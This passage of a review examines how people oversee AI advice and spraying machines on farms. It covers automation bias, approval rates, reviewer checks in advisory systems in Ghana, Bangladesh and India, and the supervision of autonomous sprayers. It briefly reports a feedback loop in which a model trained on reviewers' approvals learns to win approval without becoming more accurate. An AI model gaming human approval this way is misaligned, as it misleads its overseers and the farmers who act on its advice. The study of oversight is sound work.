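80.5% of the verdicts matched the test. Disagreement among the experts was a good warning sign, but 377 of the 487 wrong verdicts concerned leaves on which at least four of the five agreed. A grower who paid for a laboratory test only when fewer than four agreed would miss more than three quarters of the errors. A second opinion is less independent than it seems, because people with similar training tend to make similar mistakes.

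Thepbandit and colleagues also trained an image classifier, which got 87.6% of its test leaves exactly right, and they conclude that such models can outperform visual diagnosis. The comparison is unfair to the experts because the researchers tested the classifier only on leaves where at least four experts had agreed and the laboratory result was consistent with their verdict. This meant that the expert majority was right about greening on every test leaf.

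Inaccurate labels can also make a good reviewer look bad. For *AgroGround* (2026), a plant pathologist with more than eight years of diagnostic work checked 300 items from a set of labelled crop images and agreed with the labels on 249, or 83%. The pathologist judged that the named target was not visible in 25 of the 159 images labelled as showing one. A developer who scored the pathologist against the labels would count many of those judgements as human error.

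Experts don't always agree with themselves, either. *Measuring agreement among experts in classifying camera images of similar species* asked 27 experts to classify the same 40 images of wild animals twice, ten weeks apart. On average they changed seven answers, and every expert changed at least one. Weeds may be easier or harder to identify than animals, but one agronomist's quick look at a photograph is an unreliable standard for judging software. Where an error would be expensive, the answer should come from a laboratory test or an inspection of the plant in the field.

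### Do people check at all?

The best evidence on whether people check a machine's output comes from flight simulators and hospitals, and it shows three ways checking fails.

Automation bias can make people miss problems the machine fails to report and accept its wrong recommendations. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

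A reviewer may make similar errors on a weed map, leaving off a weed because the software didn't mark it or approving a needless spray because the software marked a weed there. Unlike the students, the reviewer rarely has a gauge that is always right, so someone who suspects the software is wrong usually has to walk to the plant to confirm it.

People who watch a machine that seldom fails become less vigilant. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel, and catch any engine faults that an automatic monitoring system missed. The volunteers caught 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. In a second experiment, people whose only task was monitoring caught failures very well.

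That result is more worrying for a sprayer driver than for someone reviewing images at a desk, because the driver is also steering, watching the tank and looking out for obstacles. But a desk reviewer who answers the phone between images is in much the same position as the volunteers. The experiment also suggests that people stop watching machines that perform steadily, which are the kind farmers want to buy.

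Loss of skill takes longer to appear. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four centres introduced software that highlights suspicious spots. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the software arrived and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

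An agronomist who sees only the photographs an app refers for review might lose skill in a similar way. Crop work is also seasonal, so a scout may not see a pigweed seedling between one summer and the next. Nobody appears to have measured how quickly people lose their skill at identifying weeds or diseases when software does most of the work.

### Do farmers follow good advice and reject bad advice?

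Researchers could test whether farmers catch the machine's mistakes by giving them a mixture of correct and incorrect recommendations and counting how many of each they followed. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find.

Mrisho and colleagues trained 30 extension officers in western Kenya, and their average score on the cassava photographs rose from 35% to 50%. Half of the officers then used the Nuru app for two weeks, and their scores did not change significantly further. The farmers hardly improved even after the training, from 30% to 31%. Two weeks with the app therefore did little to make its users better reviewers, but was too short to show any loss of skill.

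*Use of an AI-based annotation tool reduces inter-observer error* (Virili, Falcon and colleagues) compared an expert with a student who had never done the work. Both estimated the share of each plot covered by weeds, crops and bare soil. The student then marked photographs of the same plots with the help of AI. This narrowed the gap between student and expert by 44% for weeds, but widened it by 8% for lentils, 11% for buckwheat and 4% for soil. The study cannot show whether either of them became more accurate, because it had only one student and one expert, and no independent measurement of cover.

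People also reject advice they should take. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Similarly, a farmer who finds a few unsprayed pigweeds might go back to broadcast spraying. That could be sensible if the weeds are resistant and about to set seed, but a mistake if broadcast spraying would have missed nearly as many.

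### What a reviewer needs

Gaube and colleagues developed their framework after a seminar of researchers from computing, psychology, law and other fields. To notice a problem, a reviewer needs the relevant information and the ability to detect and interpret it. To act on the problem, the reviewer needs authority, skill, willingness and an intervention that is still feasible. Four of these conditions are easy to check on a farm.

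| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The error is visible | The photograph shows a yellow leaf, but only a soil or laboratory test would reveal the cause |
| There is enough time | An agronomist has one hour to review 1,500 patches, or 2.4 seconds for each |
| The reviewer can overrule the machine | A scout can comment on the spray plan, but only the farm manager can change it |
| The reviewer has a reason to try | The adviser's employer sells the herbicide, or pays by the number of cases closed |

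One missing condition can make the others useless. A well-paid expert with plenty of time still can't find a virus that causes no symptoms, and a scout who finds the error can't help if the sprayer has already left. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but can't prevent it.

The framework is a checklist and has not been shown to prevent errors. It has been applied on paper to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example exposed the risk that each of two overseers would leave a problem to the other. The same could easily happen with a prescription map if the farmer and the agronomist each rely on the other to check it.

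### Why a high approval rate proves little

A company may point out that its agronomists approve 95% of the software's recommendations, but that figure depends on both the quality of the software and the behaviour of the reviewers. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the approval rate would be 95% whether the reviewers rejected those 50 or rejected 50 correct ones and approved every mistake.

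| Reviewer | Approval rate | Wrong recommendations caught | Correct recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 |
| Checks carefully | 95% | 40 of 50 | 10 of 950 |
| Rejects 50 at random | 95% | 2 or 3 of 50 | 47 or 48 of 950 |

The careful reviewer and the random one have the same approval rate, but the careful one catches 80% of the errors and the random one about 5%. The company can't tell them apart from the approval log, because it doesn't show which recommendations were wrong.

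A change in the rate is just as hard to interpret. If approvals rise from 90% to 98% over a season, the software may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading. The time spent on each case can help distinguish the two. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, treat it as a warning when reviews get shorter while approvals stay the same, or when difficult cases take no longer than easy ones. But reviews can also get shorter as reviewers gain experience, since someone who has seen a thousand pigweed seedlings will work faster than a beginner.

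Reviewers' approvals can also mislead the developer. Mitchell and colleagues, who write mainly about software agents, describe a loop in which tired people approve whatever reads smoothly and the developer trains the next version on those approvals. The new version may get better at winning approval without becoming more accurate. In crop advice, it could give confident diagnoses that leave out a second possible cause.

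### Do the remedies work?

A position paper by Mitchell and colleagues lists many ways to keep reviewers alert but does not measure how well each one works. The evidence in this section comes from the experiments below, none of which involved farms.

The most direct way to measure how many errors a reviewer catches is to plant known errors in the queue and count the catches, but this takes a fair number of cases for a precise estimate. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 56% and 94%. Catching 80 of 100 narrows the range to between 71% and 87%. Reviewing 100 planted cases at five seconds each takes a little over eight minutes.

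Planted errors might also improve detection, because people overlook things they rarely find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in pictures that resembled luggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, adding 100 planted errors raises the share of errors in the queue from 1% to 10%. However, Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that the effect of rarity largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many misses were hasty key presses. A review screen should therefore have an "undo" button, which may take less work than planting errors.

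The planted cases need to resemble the software's real mistakes, or the score will overstate how well reviewers catch them. The best ones are old errors confirmed in the field or the laboratory. They also have to be removed before the map goes to the sprayer, since a planted false positive left in will get sprayed. Mitchell and colleagues add that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well without reviewing any better. Reviewers who recognise the planted cases can get a perfect score and still miss the real errors.

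A reviewer can write down a diagnosis before seeing the software's answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

So the method makes people more independent, which helps only if their own judgement is good. Judging by the 2020 cassava scores, it would suit a trained researcher but might lead an extension officer to reject many correct diagnoses. It also saves little time, because the reviewer has to diagnose every case from scratch. A farm could reserve it for a few expensive decisions, such as whether to spray a whole field with fungicide, and for a small random sample of the rest. The sample would show whether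 the reviewer's unaided skill was declining.

**Rotating reviewers.** Rotation can mean changing the reviewer or having the same reviewer work without the software for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, studied temporary work without automation in a flight simulator. After people had temporarily taken over the monitoring themselves, they were better at catching the automatic system's failures when it resumed. An agronomist could do something similar by scouting one field a week without the app. This takes longer, and the experiment doesn't show that it would preserve skill over several seasons. Changing the reviewer requires a second qualified person, whom many farms don't have.

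Requiring reviewers to type a reason for each approval may help them catch mistakes. The nearest evidence comes from another flight simulation. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students overlooked fewer problems and followed fewer wrong recommendations when told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But they expected to explain themselves to a person, which is a stronger incentive than a text box on a screen.

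Requiring a written reason for every weed patch would be unworkable. At 20 seconds each, 1,500 patches would take more than eight hours, and most entries would soon be a stock phrase such as "looks like pigweed". Choosing a product or treating a whole field does justify a sentence or two. The reviewer's answer is more informative if answering requires looking at the evidence. For a yellowing citrus leaf, the screen could prompt the reviewer to name a feature of the pattern that points to greening rather than a zinc shortage. A reviewer who can't name one has a good reason to send the leaf to a laboratory.

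## How is agronomic advice checked before a farmer acts on it?

A reviewer who confirms that a photograph shows fall armyworm, a caterpillar that eats maize, has checked only the diagnosis. The recommended insecticide may be a poor choice for that pest, or may not be registered for maize in that country. The dose may be right for a hectare but wrong for the farmer's knapsack tank. The maize may be past the growth stage at which the label allows spraying, or the farmer may plan to harvest before the required waiting time ends, which could leave residues in the grain. The advice may also fail to mention gloves or a mask.

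Advice on spraying has to get six details right: product, registration, dose, growth stage, waiting time and protective equipment. If software got each one right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, it would get all six right in 74% of its answers (0.95^6).

GROW's *Battle of the Bots* shows that chatbots can do much worse on treatment questions than on general ones. Four American weed scientists put 24 typical farmers' questions to ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Google Gemini and ExtensionBot, a smaller chatbot that draws on university extension services. Overall scores ranged from 51% to 60%, but on herbicide labels ExtensionBot scored 43% and the other three between 19% and 33%. Label answers were more often incomplete than false. All four chatbots correctly said that clethodim can control grasses in alfalfa, but none told the user to read the label. Many versions of a label circulate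 online, and only the one on the container applies. The testers got different answers when they repeated questions, so the scores may not hold for the same chatbots today.

A chatbot can give a bad recommendation even when the user names the weed. In 2024, the University of California's UC Rice Blog asked ChatGPT how to manage weedy rice in flooded fields, and ChatGPT suggested products containing penoxsulam or propanil. Weedy rice is the same species as the crop, so a herbicide that is safe on rice tends to spare the weed too. The blog warned readers not to treat ChatGPT's answers as recommendations.

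### From database to officer

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Pezego-HITL*, describe an advisory system for Ghana that combines automatic checks with review by government extension officers. In one of their examples, a farmer near Ejura has three armyworm larvae per maize plant, and the forecast is for rain within 24 hours. The system handles such a report in six steps:

1. It searches a memory of answers that officers have already approved. If an earlier case is similar enough, the farmer gets that answer immediately and the remaining steps do not run.
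2. Otherwise, it turns the report into a query to a pesticide database, which returns the products and conditions that apply to the crop, pest and growth stage.
3. A language model drafts advice from the database results, the weather and the location. Its instructions forbid any chemical that the results do not list.
4. A second call to the model checks the draft against the official register, the dose limits for the growth stage and any regional bans. If the draft breaks a rule, the system rewrites it.
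5. An extension officer from the farmer's area approves or edits the draft before the farmer sees it.
6. The approved answer enters the memory, and the developers use the officer's edits to improve the instructions and find gaps in the database.

The language model that writes the draft also checks it in step 4, so the check is not fully independent. If the model misreads a database entry while drafting, it could miss the error when checking.

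Li and colleagues compared five arrangements on 1,240 simulated pest reports. They counted an answer as compliant only if it broke none of the rules, so an otherwise correct answer failed if it gave one wrong dose.

| Arrangement | Compliant answers | 95% of answers ready within |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 62% | 8.4 seconds |
| Model with passages found by text search | 71% | 12.1 seconds |
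| Model with database queries | 83% | 14.8 seconds |
| Several model calls that criticise and rewrite drafts | 89% | 28.6 seconds |
| Full system, with reuse of approved answers | 94% | 12.9 seconds |

Replacing text search with database queries produced the largest improvement. Text search can return a passage about an insecticide that closely resembles the question but concerns the wrong crop or growth stage, whereas a database query can require both to match. With a smaller model that an extension service could run on its own computers, compliance rose from 44% for the model alone to 86% for the full system.

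The times in the table cover only computing, so a draft that is ready in 13 seconds may not be reviewed for hours. Of the officers surveyed, 70% took between 2 and 24 hours to give a farmer a recommendation before they had the app, and each officer supported about 1,480 farmers on average.

Evidence on the officers' own checking comes from 135 reports produced during training workshops. Officers accepted 116 of the drafts, including 14 that they reworded without changing the agronomy, and made substantive changes to the other 19. In 16 of those 19, they changed the advice on which pesticide to use or the dose, for example by adding the brand names that local shops sell or stating how many millilitres to put in a knapsack sprayer. They changed the safety instructions in nine reports and the advice on scouting or cultivation in nine, and some reports needed more than one kind of change.

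About one draft in seven still needed a correction or lacked a useful local detail after the database query and the automatic check. The 116 acceptances are weaker evidence, because nobody independently checked whether those drafts were right, and automation bias would lead officers to accept more of them. Officers may also read more carefully in a training session than during an armyworm outbreak.

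### An old approval for a new field

The full system answered 739 of the 1,240 simulated reports, or 59.6%, from its memory. In real use, those answers would reach farmers based on an officer's approval of an earlier case, without any officer looking at the new report.

The system reuses an answer only if the crop, pest and growth-stage category match exactly. It then calculates a similarity score:

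similarity = 0.6 × location match + 0.4 × match between the damage descriptions.

The system releases the old answer if the score is at least 0.83. If the location matches perfectly, the damage descriptions need a similarity of only 0.575, because 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.575 = 0.83. Two reports from the same district could therefore receive the same answer even if one farmer described a few chewed leaves and the other described ruined plants.

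The formula also has no term for the weather or the age of the approval. Suppose an officer approved an insecticide for maize near Ejura in a dry week. The system could send the same advice to a neighbour the day before heavy rain, which might wash the product off. It could also recommend a product that lost its registration after the approval, unless somebody had removed the old answer. The conditions for using a product can change too, as they did for dicamba in February 2026.

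Reusing answers probably still improved compliance in the simulation. If the new answers were as compliant as those from the criticise-and-rewrite arrangement (89%), about 97% of the reused ones must have complied to bring the overall figure to 94%. By that estimate, about 20 of the 739 reused answers broke a rule, compared with about 55 of the 501 new ones. In real use, though, an officer would have a chance to catch the faulty new answers, while the faulty reused ones would go straight to farmers.

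Of 36 farmers surveyed, 34 agreed that knowing an officer had checked their report made them trust the advice more. A reused answer labelled "officer verified" gains that trust even though no officer has seen the farmer's report. A more accurate label would be "An officer approved this advice for a similar case on 3 June".

### A model as judge

No officer reviewed any of the 1,240 simulated answers, so the 94% measures the software and its stored answers, not the officers' checking. The share of reused answers also depends on how often the simulated cases resemble each other. Real reports could be more varied, or nearly identical during an outbreak.

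A larger language model classified answers as compliant or non-compliant. Li and colleagues compared its classifications with the officers' decisions on the 135 workshop reports. The model flagged 16 of the 19 drafts that officers had changed and wrongly flagged 2 of the 116 they had accepted. Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 91.9% and a kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

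Neither figure follows from the counts. The judge agreed with the officers on 16 + 114 = 130 of the 135 reports, which is 96.3%. Chance alone would give 76.3% agreement, so

kappa = (0.963 − 0.763) / (1 − 0.763) = 0.84.

The reported figures understate the agreement that the counts imply. Either the counts or the two summary figures must be wrong.

Even if the counts are right, 19 faulty drafts are too few to show how well the judge finds faults. A judge that caught 16 of them could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 60% to 97%. The comparison also tests whether the judge agrees with officers about which drafts need editing, which is slightly different from testing compliance. An officer might improve a draft that broke no rule by adding a local brand name, so the judge could agree with officers and still be poor at finding illegal doses.

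Li and colleagues asked 30 officers whether they had ever noticed a mistake, and 14 agreed that they had. Li and colleagues describe this as officers noticing mistakes or mismatches in nearly half of the cases, but the survey didn't measure how often the system is wrong.

### What a rule can check

Some details can be checked without a second language model. *KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bengali advisory system that runs fixed checks before and after the model drafts an answer. If a farmer asks which pesticide to use without naming a crop, the system asks for the crop before it searches for guidance. If the text mentions potato but the photograph shows rice, it withholds chemical advice until the farmer chooses one of the two crops. If a farmer asks about paraquat, a highly poisonous herbicide, it gives the number of a government call centre instead of an answer.

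After the model drafts an answer, the system compares every dose with the retrieved guidance and a permitted range, then deletes any sentence whose dose lacks support. Reza and colleagues inserted 118 wrong doses into answers they had verified. The check removed 114 and rejected none of the 38 original answers. In one demonstration, it deleted a dose ten times too high.

Such rules depend heavily on their word lists. When the filter for dangerous requests recognised only formal English and Bengali, it caught 1 of 85 test requests written in informal or indirect wording. Once the system converted spellings such as "parakwat" to the standard term, the filter caught all 85. Another filter removed guidance about the wrong crop from all 400 test searches, judged by its own list of crop names. When people inspected 30 of those searches, four still contained guidance on carrots, sweet potatoes or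 forest trees, which were not on the list.

The dose check also can't detect a wrong diagnosis, a harvest planned for next week or a missing instruction to wear a mask. Deleting a bad dose could leave the farmer with a product name but no amount, and the farmer might guess. It would be safer to withhold the product name as well, or pass the question to a person. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) proposes that, for high-risk questions, the system should judge whether it has enough evidence before it drafts an answer, refuse or call in a person where necessary, and keep a log.

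### When the farmer corrects the plan

Officers in Ghana often added information that the database lacked, such as which brands local shops stocked. Growers have even more such information about their own farms. Wang, Zhang and colleagues let growers use it to revise a fertiliser plan for winter wheat in England (*Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture*, 2026).

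At sowing, a statistical model sets the season's total nitrogen and divides it into doses. In spring, the grower reports what has changed, for example that the soil is too wet for a tractor or that the spreader cannot apply more than 100 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare in one pass. A language model then proposes new doses, but it cannot raise the season's total. An agronomist confirms, changes or rejects every proposal before the grower receives it.

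The researchers logged 18 requests or problems that led to a proposed change on two commercial farms and two field trials in 2025–26. Six concerned weather, four machinery, four cost and three grain protein. The remaining one was an error by the language model, which applied the reasoning for animal-feed wheat to a field of milling wheat. Milling wheat needs about 13% protein, which usually takes more nitrogen late in the season. The agronomist caught the mistake and reversed it the same day.

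The cap on total nitrogen could not have caught that error, because every proposal stayed within it. A plan within the cap can still schedule nitrogen too early or leave out the late dose that raises protein. The agronomist was therefore checking whether the plan suited the crop's intended use, while the software enforced the cap. The review was useful because it caught this error, but that doesn't show how many others it missed.

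Wang and colleagues compared the recommended nitrogen with standard practice in two commercially run trials (C1 and C2). They followed the plan from sowing without changes in 2024–25 and used the plan as revised during the season in 2025–26.

| Trial and season | Plan | Nitrogen saved | Yield, plan / standard (tonnes per hectare) | Protein, plan / standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, 2024–25 | Fixed | 38.4% | 7.16 / 7.52 | 14.08% / 14.90% |
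| C2, 2024–25 | Fixed | 17.6% | 10.91 / 11.00 | 11.46% / 12.22% |
| C1, 2025–26 | Revised | 24.1% | 6.28 / 6.14 | 12.90% / 13.33% |
| C2, 2025–26 | Revised | 12.5% | 6.72 / 6.90 | 14.16% / 13.90% |

In 2025–26 the plan used 220 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare instead of 290 at C1, and 210 instead of 240 at C2. None of the yield differences was statistically significant. But each treatment had only four plots, and the researchers did not formally test whether the yields were equivalent, so a real loss of yield could have gone undetected.

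The fixed plan had a clearer disadvantage in protein. In 2024–25 protein was lower than under standard practice at C1, C2 and all three further trials at Harper Adams University, and the difference was significant at every site except C1. The revised plan kept a late dose, and its protein did not differ significantly from standard practice at either trial. Even so, the 12.90% at C1 was just below the milling threshold, which standard practice met. Losing the price premium for milling wheat might outweigh a farmer's saving on fertiliser.

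These trials cannot show how much the growers' involvement helped, because the fields, the weather and standard practice all changed between the two seasons, and no plots in 2025–26 followed an unrevised plan. The revised plan also saved less nitrogen than the fixed one, which alone could explain the better protein. An earlier version of the model had recommended 18% more nitrogen than standard practice in 2023–24, with no gain in yield.

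The grower's part is easier to justify on practical grounds, because growers will not follow a plan that requires driving a tractor on waterlogged soil, even if its fertiliser total is accurate. Fertiliser advice is also easier to correct than most pesticide advice, since farmers apply fertiliser in several doses and can adjust the later ones, but cannot undo a single spray of the wrong insecticide.

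### FarmerChat and India's public services

Large services cannot easily have an expert review every answer before it is sent. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports that Digital Green's chatbot, FarmerChat, has reached 460,000 farmers and extension workers in five countries. Digital Green's staff mostly check the material that shapes the answers, then read a sample of the answers sent.

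*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Digital Green reviews a model's answers. Digital Green groups similar questions together, and about 20% of question types account for 70% of the volume. Reviewers prioritize common questions, unfamiliar or ambiguous ones, answers in which the model had low confidence, and answers that earlier reviewers flagged. They score each answer for accuracy, clarity, tone, safety and relevance, then correct it. They exclude answers that recommend banned pesticides or omit required safety instructions.

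Digital Green also checks the reviewers. Two people independently score 20% of the answers, and a senior agronomist settles any difference of more than one point on the five-point scale. Another 10% of the queue is answers that reviewers have scored before, which shows whether their standards are drifting. Reviewers agreed more than 90% of the time on doses and application rates, but less often on matters such as timing or the choice between organic and chemical treatment. Some of that disagreement reflects real differences between regions, so forcing a single answer could make the advice worse.

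By March 2026 the experts had reviewed over 25,000 pairs of questions and answers from India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. The corrected answers are used to train and test new models, but they do not guarantee that the next answer will be right. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-4o mini, on nearly 12,000 reviewed answers from Bihar in India. After training, the model included 50% of the experts' facts, up from 26%, but only 53% of its own facts matched theirs, down from 64%. The unmatched facts may still be true even though nobody has approved them.

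The trained model, combined with a second step that rewrote its facts for farmers, contradicted the experts on 1.4% of 200 pesticide questions, compared with 3.2% for untrained models. The difference is between about three contradictions and six, which is too few to establish an improvement.

The second part of the checking happens after farmers receive their answers. O'Reilly's *Generative AI for Farming* reported in 2024 that Digital Green manually reviewed 15% of its usage logs and repeatedly tested the service on questions with highly rated model answers. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports that five other AI advisory services in Kenya and Bihar also draw on selected agricultural documents. A study of 800 farmers found high satisfaction with these services, but a farmer can be satisfied with a clear answer that gives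 the wrong dose.

Having an expert approve every answer is difficult at scale. The Indian government's Kisan e-Mitra chatbot handles more than 8,000 queries a day in 11 languages, according to the Press Information Bureau (PIB), though many concern government payments rather than crops. If an expert spent five minutes on each query, review would take 667 hours a day and require more than 80 full-time reviewers.

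Tech Observer's *Centre Launches AI-Powered Bharat-VISTAAR Platform for Farmers* reports that Bharat-VISTAAR, a national advisory service that farmers can reach by phone, app or website, launched on 17 February 2026. The service relies on controlled sources, and NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* lists the Indian Council of Agricultural Research among its data suppliers. Firstpost reports that a chatbot will also connect farmers to the Kisan Call Centre. Farmers who doubt an answer can then ask somebody there, but this won't help a farmer who has no reason to doubt a wrong answer.

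### Approve, reuse, sample or leave it to the farmer

To compare the ways of checking advice, suppose a service gives 1,000 pesticide recommendations a day and 100 contain a serious error. A reviewer needs five minutes per recommendation and catches 80% of the errors. If the system reuses approved answers, called templates, 600 of the 1,000 questions match one, and 3% of those matches give the farmer wrong advice. Reviewers check the other 400. These rates are invented, though the share of reused answers is close to Pezego's.

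| Method | Delay for the farmer | Review time per day | Wrong answers that reach farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every answer | Until a reviewer is free | 83 hours | 20 |
| Approve templates | None for a match, otherwise until a reviewer is free | 33 hours | 26 |
| Check 15% afterwards | None | 12.5 hours | 100, of which reviewers later find 12 |
| Leave the check to the farmer | None | None | 100, and the farmer may spot some |

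Templates save 60% of the review time here but let through six more errors than full review. If 10% of answers are wrong and reviewers miss a fifth of those, full review leaves 2% of answers wrong. Templates would let through fewer errors than that if less than 2% of the matches were wrong. Reusing templates can therefore be safer than asking tired people to approve everything, provided the system matches cases strictly.

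If a reviewer misses a wrong dose in one farmer's answer, it puts one field at risk, but the same mistake in a popular template could put hundreds at risk before anyone notices. It makes sense to spend more time reviewing templates that many farmers will receive. If two agronomists each spend 15 minutes on an answer that goes to 300 farmers, the review takes six seconds per farmer. Each approval also needs an expiry date, and should lapse early if the label changes, the product loses its registration or farmers report that the treatment has failed.

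An officer should still review a few matched cases as if they were new. Reviewing 5% of the 600 daily matches would take two and a half hours a day. Over a week, the officer would see 210 cases, including about six wrong matches at the assumed rate. Those errors might show that the similarity threshold is too low.

When reviewers check answers after the farmer receives them, the farmer doesn't have to wait, but the check mainly protects later farmers. In the example, reviewers find 12 of the 100 bad answers, and a correction helps only if it arrives before the farmer sprays. Reviewing a sample is better suited to improving the service and to low-risk questions, such as how to scout for a pest.

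Leaving the check to the farmer works best when the farmer has the container, can read its label and knows the crop's stage and harvest date. Such a farmer can catch a wrong waiting time before harvest that no remote reviewer would notice. But many farmers cannot read the language on the label, and few can tell whether a product suits the disease if the app has misidentified it.

Slow approval is risky because farmers may not wait for it. Of the 36 farmers surveyed in Ghana, 24 said that before they had the app, they bought sprays from a local shop without advice. If an officer takes a day to approve a good recommendation, some farmers may buy sprays without advice again, and the check will not protect them.

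The service could send advice in two parts. It could immediately send the likely diagnosis, instructions for confirming it and any non-chemical steps, as KrishokTech does when the crop name is missing. It would hold back the product and dose until they passed the database check and either an officer approved them or they matched a current template. Officers would then spend their time on the part of the advice they changed most often in the workshops. When the service sends the product and dose, it should ask the farmer to check the crop, dose, waiting time and protective equipment against the label before opening the container.

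## How are sprayers supervised when they act on their own classifications?

See & Spray can cover up to 160 acres an hour, according to a John Deere figure in TechTarget. That is about 180 square metres a second. If each square metre has two plants to judge, the software makes about 360 decisions a second. If a person needs five seconds per decision, approving every plant at that rate would take about 1,800 people.

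If the software referred only the hard cases, say one plant in 100, the farm would still need 18 reviewers, and each answer would arrive after the sprayer had passed the plant. People can review the settings and maps before the pass, deal with exceptions during it, and inspect the field afterwards. Exceptions still need a quick response, because a fault that the driver takes ten seconds to notice will already have affected 1,800 square metres, or nearly half an acre.

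### A driver in the cab

The driver of a See & Spray machine gets more information about the equipment than about the plants. A status page lists every camera and image processor on the boom and shows the working ones in green. The driver can also open the picture from one processor at a time. Blue marks the targets the machine is spraying, green marks the crop, and no colour means the software has found neither. Koenig Equipment suggests choosing the sensitivity by switching between low and high in this view and comparing how many small weeds the system catches. A weed without colour is a miss, and the driver could see one as it happens only in this picture, but nobody can watch a whole boom this way while driving.

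Besides the sensitivity, the driver can change the speed, the target rate and the size of the sprayed patch around each detected plant. According to John Deere's *See & Spray*, operators of the variable-rate version also set the amounts of plant matter at which the rate changes. Precision Planting, which makes the competing SymphonyVision system, says the operator picks a rate for each of four levels of weed severity, a score that combines weed size and density. In both systems, a person sets the rule and the software applies it across the field.

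A driver can also think they have changed a setting when they haven't. The See & Spray display has a menu with three numbered rates for a different nozzle function. Koenig Equipment says it is a common misconception that these control the See & Spray rate.

The driver can switch to broadcast spraying, but the fallback setting can also take the machine out of targeted mode automatically. Sprayers 101 lists the triggers on the 2021 model as a boom outside its height range, a nozzle moving too fast, and a fault in the light, a sensor or a processor. Turns are a common cause because the outer end of the boom moves faster than the tractor. At 10 mph on a curve with a 50-metre radius, the outer end of a 120-foot boom moves at nearly 14 mph, which is above that model's limit of 12 mph with the nozzles pointing straight down. Operators often drive 1 or 2 mph slower to avoid this.

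Koenig Equipment generally prefers broadcast spraying as the fallback. That is sensible if the crop tolerates the herbicide, since a fault then wastes some product but misses no weeds. If the herbicide would injure the crop, the same setting kills a strip of plants when dust obscures a camera. The driver should therefore choose the fallback together with the product, and check it again whenever the product changes.

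### A drone with an approved map

A drone that sprays from a prescription map doesn't need to classify plants in flight. The person who approves the map sees the treatment zones and can redraw them before take-off. After that, the pilot can stop the flight but has little basis for correcting a zone, because a weed patch that the map left out looks like the rest of the field from a distance.

The pilot can usefully check whether the drone sprays the zones marked on the map. If a zone is three metres wide and the drone's position is off by a metre and a half, half of the zone goes untreated and an equal area beside it is sprayed needlessly. Wider zones reduce the misses but use more herbicide. The pilot could also place a few markers at the edges of one zone and check where the spray lands before treating the rest.

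### Orchard sprayers without a driver

GUSS Automation, a Californian company that John Deere bought in 2025, makes self-driving orchard sprayers. According to GUSS (2026), one employee can monitor up to eight of them on a laptop in a pickup truck. The standard model sprays the rows the operator assigns. Other models look for weeds. Robotics and Automation News (2024) describes an electric one that sprays only where it detects chlorophyll, which indicates a green plant but not whether that plant is a weed.

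The operator makes most decisions before the sprayers move. They map the orchard, drive out to check the map, and choose the nozzles, speed, pump pressure, flow rate and route. During the work, the laptop shows each sprayer's position, speed and spray rate, and gives a visual and audible alert when a sprayer detects a problem. For the herbicide model, New Atlas reports that the alert includes the machine's location and that the person who goes to it wears a vest with a wireless link.

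GUSS claims that its sprayers "eliminate human error". They may remove a tired driver's errors, but someone still types in the flow rate, and a wrong figure copied to eight machines affects eight times as many rows. The company also promises in its brochure that the operator can take quick corrective action, but the brochure does not specify which commands work from the laptop, what a sprayer does when it loses its connection, or what it does when somebody walks into the row. A buyer should get all three answers in writing.

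### A robot that stays in the field

SOLIX, a solar-powered robot from the company Solinftec, scouts for weeds and sprays them in the same pass. *Autonomous sprayer targets weeds around the clock* (Hoffmann, 2026) reports that the robot has eight cameras on a 40-foot boom and can stay with the crop to check repeatedly for new weeds. A company executive said that it was working in 13 US states and Puerto Rico and could cut herbicide use by as much as 85%.

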